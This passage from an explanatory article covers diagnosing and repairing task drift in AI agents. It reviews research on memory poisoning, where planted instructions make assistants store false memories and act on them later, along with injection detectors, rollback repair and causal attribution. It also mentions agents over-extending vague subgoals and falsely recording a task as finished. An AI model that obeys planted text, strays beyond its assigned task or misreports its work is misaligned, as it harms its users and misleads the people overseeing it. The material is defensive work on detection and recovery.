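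The classifier ranked a document with an inserted instruction above a clean one at least 99 per cent of the time on all six models tested, including for kinds of attack absent from its training data. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, several languages and subtle wording, the figure was 93.4 per cent. Retraining on similar material raised it to 98.9 per cent.

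The activation differences were about as large when the model ignored the instruction as when it obeyed. Harmless instructions also count as task drift, because Abdelnabi and colleagues hold that a model should never treat data as instructions. An alarm therefore shows that the agent has read something it perceives as an instruction. The shop would still need a rerun to find out whether that text made the agent turn to the checkout. The method also requires access to activations, which customers of a hosted model usually lack. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

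### Tracing a change to stored memory

Stored memory makes the search for a cause longer, because the text that caused a problem may have disappeared weeks before the agent acts on what it stored. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted instructions in documents to make assistants store false memories about their users. In later sessions, without the document, the assistants often retrieved these memories and acted on them. Some models were much more susceptible than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory in only 15 of 200 cases meant to influence its later actions.

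The shop may therefore have to run the test twice. Rerunning Monday's session without the note would show whether the note caused the checkout work. Rerunning the earlier session without a suspect document would show whether that document caused the agent to write the note. The second test is possible only if the shop kept the earlier session's records.

Testing every retrieved memory this way is slow, so *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) runs the experiments in advance and trains a model to predict their results. To produce the training data, it restores an agent to the point before an action and lets the agent continue twice, once with its original memories and once with a single memory neutralised. A language model neutralises the memory by rewriting it to remove suspected harmful instructions while keeping useful facts.

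The comparison records four possible effects of neutralising the memory: the agent's next action changes, an attack no longer succeeds, a policy violation no longer occurs, or a failed task succeeds. The researchers repeat each comparison three times and keep the majority result for each effect. They then train a seven-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability of each effect from the information the agent had before acting. In use, DriftGuard takes the highest of the four probabilities as the memory's risk score and rewrites the memory if the score reaches a threshold.

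Majority voting reduces the influence of chance, but it can hide a cause that acts only sometimes. Suppose a memory leads to a successful attack in 40 per cent of runs, and neutralising it always prevents the attack. With three comparisons, at least two would show this effect only 35 per cent of the time, so the training data would usually record that neutralising the memory had not stopped an attack.

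The table gives DriftGuard's accuracy on three memory-poisoning benchmarks for agents that use GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Benchmark | Retrieved memories that cause drift | Share of these detected, with false alarms on 10% of other memories | Share of flagged memories that cause drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 46% |
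| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 19% |

DriftGuard did better than the three large language models that Pan and colleagues asked to rank the same memories, but it still flagged more harmless memories than harmful ones at this setting. A false alarm may do little damage, since the system rewrites a memory instead of deleting it. In separate tests as a defence, DriftGuard reduced the success rate of one delayed attack from 77 to 3 per cent and raised the agent's task success from 12 to 56 per cent.

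The prediction method added an average of 1.5 seconds and 986 tokens per task, while rerunning the agent without each memory in turn took roughly 20 times as long. The method is faster because it predicts the results of those reruns instead of performing them, so an investigator who wants evidence about a particular incident should still do the reruns for the few memories with the highest scores.

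The score also doesn't separate poisoned memories from the agent's own mistakes. If the agent had wrongly noted that the invoice repair was finished, correcting the note might make a failed task succeed, which is one of the four effects. Correcting a planted note with the same words would have the same effect. Pan and colleagues tested DriftGuard only on poisoning benchmarks, so its accuracy on mistaken memories is unknown.

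### Repairing the damage without naming the source

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, August 2026) addresses what should happen after drift begins. It attributes drift either to hidden malicious instructions or to an agent that "over-extended a vague sub-goal on its own". It sorts cases by whether the cause is still present and whether the agent changed anything outside its own context.

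| Case | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent only read data, and a passing error caused the drift | Return to an earlier step |
| The agent only read data, but the cause remains, such as a poisoned email | Return to an earlier step and warn the agent about the cause |
| The agent changed something, such as a file or a payment | Hand the case to a person |

Another detector must first supply a suspected starting point. A small language model then works backwards from there, judging whether each step served the task and listing any changes the agent made. It stops after several acceptable steps in a row and chooses whether to roll back the changes or report to a person.

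The researchers tested the system on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications. In the version with a passing cause, an agent using GPT-4o scored 35.3 per cent for task completion without drift, zero with drift and no repair, and 27.5 per cent after repair by the small model. With a lasting cause, the scores were 42.5, zero and 35.0 per cent. Repair worked less well when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, partly because that model often failed to use the warning.

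These results concern repair and do not show that the system can identify the source of the drift. The system writes a short reason for each judgement but has no output that labels a case as an attack or a vague subgoal. The experiments also included no vague subgoals. Even in the version with a temporary cause, the researchers made the agent drift by inserting a malicious instruction into its message history.

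A rollback can still give a clue to the cause. If the shop's agent returns to the invoices after a rollback and stays there, a chance error or something in the discarded steps may have caused the detour. If it turns to the checkout again, the cause may still be in its documents, its memory or the model. As with any rerun, the shop would need several attempts to tell these cases apart.

### When several inputs act together

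Changing one input at a time can mislead when two inputs contribute to the deviation. Suppose an agent's context contains a customer's complaint and a stored note about helping the checkout team. The agent deviates in 70 per cent of runs with both inputs and in 10 per cent with neither. If the increase requires both, removing either one lowers the rate by 60 points, so each seems responsible for the whole increase. If either is enough to produce the increase, removing just one changes nothing, so both seem harmless.

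Shah divides the responsibility with Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. For a complaint $A$ and a note $B$, the complaint's share is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big],$$

where $v$ is the deviation rate with only the listed inputs present. When both are needed, this gives $\tfrac12(0.1-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.1)=0.3$. When either is enough, it gives $\tfrac12(0.7-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.7)=0.3$. Each input therefore receives half of the 60-point effect in both cases.

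The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and running each one 20 times would take 20,480 runs. Shah therefore estimates the values from a sample of orderings. In a simulated system where two steps jointly caused a failure, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. The method has no comparable validation on real agents. DriftGuard neutralises one memory at a time when it creates its training data, so it can miss harmful combinations.

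### From a cause to a motive

A successful removal test shows that an input changed the agent's behaviour, but not why someone wrote it. In the shop's example, the result makes unprompted drift unlikely, but pressured drift and manipulation both remain possible. To tell which occurred, the shop has to find out where the comment came from. Text hidden from human readers, a stolen account or identical comments in unrelated projects would suggest an attack, while a comment from a long-standing customer who had already complained by telephone would suggest honest pressure.

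Memory can make even this investigation inconclusive. An agent may combine a planted claim with a colleague's honest mistake in a single summary, and later sessions may rewrite that summary several times. Removing the whole entry would show that it affected the agent's behaviour, but not which part was responsible. The shop could restore the parts separately only if it had kept the earlier versions.

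Missing records can make the test impossible. A replay needs the exact text that tools returned, the contents of memory and the same model version, so a list of actions is not nearly enough. The shop also can't repeat a real payment or send customers the same email 20 times, so it needs simulated tools that respond as the originals did. Shah's method excludes real tools with side effects for this reason.

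A classifier can guess the cause from an existing record, without rerunning the task. In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this for faults inserted into simulated household tasks. The F1 score, averaged over the possible answers, was about 0.85 for identifying who was responsible and 0.49 for identifying what had gone wrong. The record already listed who acted at each step, which may have made it easy to identify who was responsible. The possible answers did not include an attacker.

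Finding no external cause supports unprompted drift without proving it. If unprompted drift and manipulation are the only candidates, and drift is three times as common, the odds of drift start at 3 to 1. If the tests find an external cause in 80 per cent of manipulated runs and wrongly indicate a cause in 10 per cent of drifting runs, finding none multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The odds become 13.5 to 1, which leaves about a 7 per cent chance of manipulation. The tests may have missed it because the shop tested the wrong document or because the attacker spread an instruction over several.

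The case for drift is stronger if another change makes the deviation disappear. If the agent stops deviating when given a clean history, it was probably copying its own earlier behaviour. If it stops when a line omitted from a summary is restored, it had probably lost an instruction. If it deviates only after a model update, with the same prompt, memory and tools, the update is the likely cause.

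### Which responses depend on the cause

Before anyone knows the cause, the shop can stop the run, suspend the agent's access to payments and customer data, and check what the agent changed. It should also copy the context, memory and files before repairing them. If the shop deletes the suspicious note before copying it, it can no longer run the test with the note in place.

Later steps depend on what the tests find.

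| Likely cause | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| Planted text | Remove it, find other agents and memories that took it in, and investigate the account that posted it |
| Honest pressure | State who may change the agent's priorities, and pass the complaint to a person |
| Lost instruction | Keep the instruction outside the summary |
| Copied behaviour | Clear old actions from the context and keep the instructions |
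| Model update | Return to the previous version |

Mistaking an attack for drift leaves the planted text in place. The opposite mistake can waste the shop's time and make it treat a customer as an intruder, while the agent keeps drifting. If the shop can't tell an attack from honest pressure, it can require a person's approval before the agent starts work suggested by the issue tracker, which would help in either case.
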